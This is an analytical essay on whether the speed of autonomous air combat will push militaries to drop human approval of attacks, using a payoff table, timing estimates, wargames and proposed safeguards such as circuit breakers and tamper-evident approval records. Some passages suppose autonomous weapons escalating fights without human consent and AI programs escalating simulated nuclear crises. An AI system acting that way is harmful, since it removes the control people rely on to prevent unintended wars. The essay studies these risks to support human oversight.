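Computers can speed up decisions in combat, but weapons still take time to reach their targets. A computer may choose a target in a thousandth of a second, while a missile fired from 60 kilometres away takes about 50 seconds to arrive.

Officials have made similar claims. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, spoke in 2015 of fighting at "machine speed". The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine says US forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems.

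### Why both sides might give up approval

Suppose two air forces each decide whether to require human approval for every attack. If both keep approval, each scores 0. The other outcomes depend on four quantities:

- *G* is what a side gains by dropping approval while its opponent keeps it.
- *L* is what a side loses by keeping approval while its opponent drops it.
- *C* is the cost of dropping approval, such as airliners and friendly aircraft shot down by mistake.
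- *E* is the extra cost to each side if both drop approval, mainly from fights that nobody intended.

The results below use invented values of 4 for *G* and *L* and 1 for *C* and *E*. Side A's score comes first.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
| A drops approval | 3, −4 | −2, −2 |

Dropping approval raises A's score from 0 to 3 if B keeps approval, and from −4 to −2 if B drops it. A therefore drops approval whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons in the same way. Both end up with −2, although each would score 0 if both kept approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

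The dilemma exists only if *G* is greater than *C* and *L* is greater than *C* + *E*. Different values change the outcome:

- If mistakes are very costly, with *C* at 6, each side does better by keeping approval whatever the other does.
- If *G* is only 0.5 but *L* is still 4, each side prefers to keep approval as long as the other does. This could describe two states that have little to gain from a war but fear losing one. They need a way to reassure each other.
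- If unintended fights are very costly, with *E* at 5, each side wants to be the only one that drops approval. One of them may rush to do so first, hoping that the other will then hold back.

The argument from speed assumes that *G* and *L* are large and mostly leaves out *C* and *E*. All four can differ between a dogfight, a long-range missile fight and the defence of an airfield.

### What ten seconds are worth

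Accounts of air battles rarely separate the effect of a quick decision from that of a better radar or missile, but the two can be compared. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, a side that can identify its opponent and fire from 6 kilometres farther away gains ten seconds, which offsets a ten-second wait for human approval. If it can do this at 100 kilometres and its opponent only at 60, it gains 67 seconds and can easily spare ten for approval.

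Ten seconds matter more when equal aircraft detect each other at the same moment, because the side that fires first may force the other to turn away before it can shoot. They also matter when many attackers arrive together and one person has to check them one at a time.

Byrnes himself attributes victory in large part to stealth and detection. He wrote that the aircraft with the most processing power and the best software to use it gets the "first look." This is a good reason to use software to process radar signals faster, but not to let it approve the shot.

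He mentions a 2002 engagement in which faster decisions might have made no difference. An armed Predator fired a Stinger missile at an Iraqi MiG and lost, allegedly because the missile had a guidance fault.

Physical limits also make hyperwar less plausible in the air than in computer networks. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that logistics constrain physical war, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. An unmanned jet has to fly to the battle and return to rearm after firing its missiles.

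### Asking before the last second

When a close gun attack lasts about a second, a person can usefully approve the shot only before the aircraft meet. Byrnes proposed dividing an engagement into five phases: searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill. For each phase, an air force would decide how much the aircraft may do by itself and when it must contact its operator. In his imagined fight, the FQ-X fires only after it has clearance.

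His best-known argument is therefore for machines that fly and choose tactics, but he does not insist that they also authorise every attack. He wants to limit contact with the operator partly for stealth, since radio signals can reveal the aircraft's position.

Whether early approval preserves human judgement depends on what can change before the shot. An operator who approves one missile against an identified bomber can set the approval to expire after two minutes, or sooner if the software loses track of the bomber, or if the bomber flies over a town or turns for home. The operator cannot set conditions for changes they did not foresee, so someone may still need to watch and be able to cancel the shot.

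Byrnes also suggested letting unmanned aircraft fire freely at other unmanned aircraft while requiring human consent to kill a person. Two unmanned aircraft could then fight without waiting for consent, but their software would have to know whether anyone was on board the target. The target's type may not show this. For example, Moscioni (2025) says in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* that the American B-21 bomber can fly with or without a crew.

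### Wingmen instead of replacements

In the paper, written for Harvard's Belfer Center, Moscioni, who trained as a mechanical engineer and flew the EA-18G Growler for the US Navy, argues that drones will accompany fighter pilots for the foreseeable future. Earlier predictions that pilots would disappear now look wrong. In 2015 the Secretary of the Navy said the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter his department bought, but in March 2025 the US Air Force announced a new crewed fighter, the F-47. Photographs suggest that China's new J-36 and J-50 also have cockpits.

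Moscioni expects software to handle manoeuvres while a person plans the engagement and chooses targets and weapons. He names several obstacles to fuller autonomy, including pilots' lack of trust, delays in AI systems, unexpected behaviour and ethical concerns. He holds this view despite the simulator victory of 2020, partly because both sides flew the same type of aircraft and differences between types matter greatly in a dogfight.

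The F-47 is good evidence that the US Air Force does not expect faster combat to make pilots useless soon, but it is weaker evidence that people will keep approving attacks. A pilot in an F-47 could order several drones to fire at will, while operators on the ground could approve every shot by an air force with no crewed fighters. Moscioni also recommends keeping crewed military aircraft until the end of the century, despite having just listed long-range forecasts that failed.

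There are other reasons to doubt that an opponent will drop approval. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control. A major obstacle to the US military's adoption of AI is already the difficulty of proving that it is reliable in critical systems. A commander might lose friendly aircraft by dropping approval to gain ten seconds.

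However, a false belief that the opponent has stopped requiring human approval could have the same effect as a true one. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that there is no AI arms race, but that countries that believe there is one may cut corners on testing.

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, a researcher at the think tank, predicted that Russia would respond to American autonomous weapons mainly with nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, partly because its budget was limited. He made this prediction before the war in Ukraine gave Russia much more reason to build drones. If he was right, dropping human approval would not be the only way to respond to a faster enemy, though relying more on nuclear weapons could be even more dangerous.

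### When machines react to machines

If both sides stop requiring human approval, their software may start a fight that neither government wants. Scharre compares this danger to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index briefly fell about 9 per cent. At one point, high-frequency trading programs passed futures contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds but buying only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's computer then paused trading in these contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes.

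Two air forces could get into a similar loop. Suppose one unmanned aircraft's radar locks on to an opposing aircraft by mistake. The second aircraft's software treats this as a threat and locks on in return. The first aircraft then launches a missile, and the second launches one back. If each response takes a second, both missiles are in the air three seconds after the first lock, before an unprepared person could understand what was happening.

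The rest of the battle would be slower than a market crash. Reinforcements 200 kilometres away would take more than 13 minutes to arrive at 250 metres per second, so leaders would have some time to stop the fighting. But they would already have lost aircraft and might not know why. Exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades in the 2010 crash, but nobody can undo a shootdown. Nor does any institution have the power to stop both air forces as an exchange can stop trading.

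Laird describes how such fights could spread. A government that fears a sudden attack may strike first, and combat may move too fast for diplomacy. In his example, set around 2030, NATO sends autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel an invasion force from the Baltic region. Russia also uses such air-defence and command networks to protect its nuclear forces, so it might think NATO was preparing to disarm them. Laird adds that if one side reduced its attacks to allow negotiations, the other side's software might use the pause to advance.

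Horowitz takes a similar risk seriously. A country that fears losing a conventional war very quickly might plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or let local commanders launch them without further orders. But he notes that nuclear war plans already account for the possibility of rapid defeat. He thinks there is too little evidence to say how AI will affect nuclear stability.

Horowitz's earlier work, summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, distinguishes the speed of autonomous weapons from the loss of human control. A naval mine can wait for months and then attack with no person involved, while a missile can fly at several times the speed of sound after a person has chosen its target. Slowing a weapon down would therefore not be enough to restore human control.

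### Autonomous forces in wargames

In 2020 RAND tested these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, including Laird. Human players directed forces with AI and autonomous weapons and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. RAND reports that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. This could be dangerous, because giving weapons more autonomy also makes an accidental attack more likely. The signal works only if the opponent learns of the change.

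The game suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than unmanned ones, possibly because a government puts its own people at risk when it sends a crewed fighter. Yet players did not necessarily treat replacing crewed forces with unmanned ones as a sign of weaker commitment.

A wargame like this can show how escalation might happen but not how often it would. The players know that nobody will die, and the organisers decide what the imaginary weapons can do. To isolate the effect of speed, RAND would have to run the same crisis many times, with fast systems in some games and slow ones in others. RAND's recommendations include playing more scenarios.

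CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used a more experimental method to study AI in a crisis, running games in 2023 with players randomly assigned to different conditions. Random assignment makes it easier to tell whether a difference in behaviour comes from the technology or from the players, but people may act differently in a real crisis than in a game.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI programs play out a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. They argue that the cause of escalation by AI is still unknown. Their game also concerns a different danger from RAND's, because a program that chooses a country's strategy has far more freedom than software that flies a jet on patrol.

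### When faster defence reassures

Speed can also make a crisis safer. Horowitz points out that software that recognises a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and people need three minutes to confirm the launch, leaders have seven minutes to decide. Software that reliably confirmed the launch in 30 seconds would give them nine and a half minutes.

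A fast defence could reassure a government in another way. If unmanned jets can protect an airfield from a surprise attack, its commander has less reason to attack first for fear of losing everything on the ground. In the payoff table, this reduces *L*, because a side that still requires human approval for its own attacks is less vulnerable to an opponent that does not.

The same jets may not reassure the opponent. If the jets can leave the airfield and attack, they might protect their owner from retaliation after a first strike. An interceptor that must stay near its base is easier to recognise as defensive than an armed jet with a range of 2,000 kilometres. Horowitz expects nuclear-armed states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are confident that their own forces would survive an attack, so the effect of faster defences depends partly on whether the other side remains confident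 that its forces would survive.

### Rules for keeping apart

Agreements about behaviour may be easier to reach than a ban on autonomous weapons. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement under which countries would share information about their use of military systems that rely on machine learning. Its model is the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between warships and aircraft.

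The old rules leave a gap for uncrewed aircraft. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and flew in front of it. CNAS (2024) argues that these actions would have violated the US–Russian agreement if the MQ-9 had carried a crew.

Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, tested possible new rules in a wargame with the Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, in which an American carrier group supports the Philippines in the South China Sea and both the United States and China have large unmanned forces. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refuses.

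Shugart argues that the United States would give up little by adopting rules for safe behavior alone, because it would probably program its unmanned vehicles to behave safely anyway, and its own vehicles would at least cause less confusion. Such rules avoid the prisoner's dilemma because following them is worthwhile whatever the opponent does. A promise never to fire without human approval is harder to make alone if requiring approval really does take away the chance to win.

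It is also harder to check, because inspectors can count aircraft and missiles, but a jet that needs approval may look the same as one that does not. Even if both governments let inspectors read their software, either could load a different version afterwards. Engineers have loaded a different version of the X-62A's software while the jet waited to take off.

Two countries could agree to keep armed unmanned aircraft at least 100 kilometres from each other's forces in peacetime. This limit would be easier to verify because radar could reveal many violations without access to secret software. If two jets broke the rule and flew directly at each other from 100 kilometres apart, each at 250 metres per second, they would meet in 200 seconds. A missile averaging 1,000 metres per second would take 100 seconds to cross that distance, long enough for people to make some decisions. Neither side would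 be likely to respect the limit in a war.

Scharre considers "circuit breakers" vital and a total ban unlikely. In the air, a circuit breaker could be an agreed radio message that orders both sides' unmanned aircraft to stop firing and turn away. Each side would need to verify the message, since an enemy could otherwise fake it to escape an attack. During a 30-second pause, an aircraft that ignored the order could fly another 7.5 kilometres towards its target. Turning away is therefore a better test of compliance than holding fire, because the other side can see it on radar.

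Governments could also check approvals after an incident. Each aircraft would record who approved a shot, when, and what the sensors showed. Every day, each side would give the other a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that doesn't reveal their contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. After a disputed shootdown, investigators could check the records against that code to detect later tampering. They would still need other evidence, such as radio intercepts or witness accounts, to tell whether a person had actually made the recorded decision.
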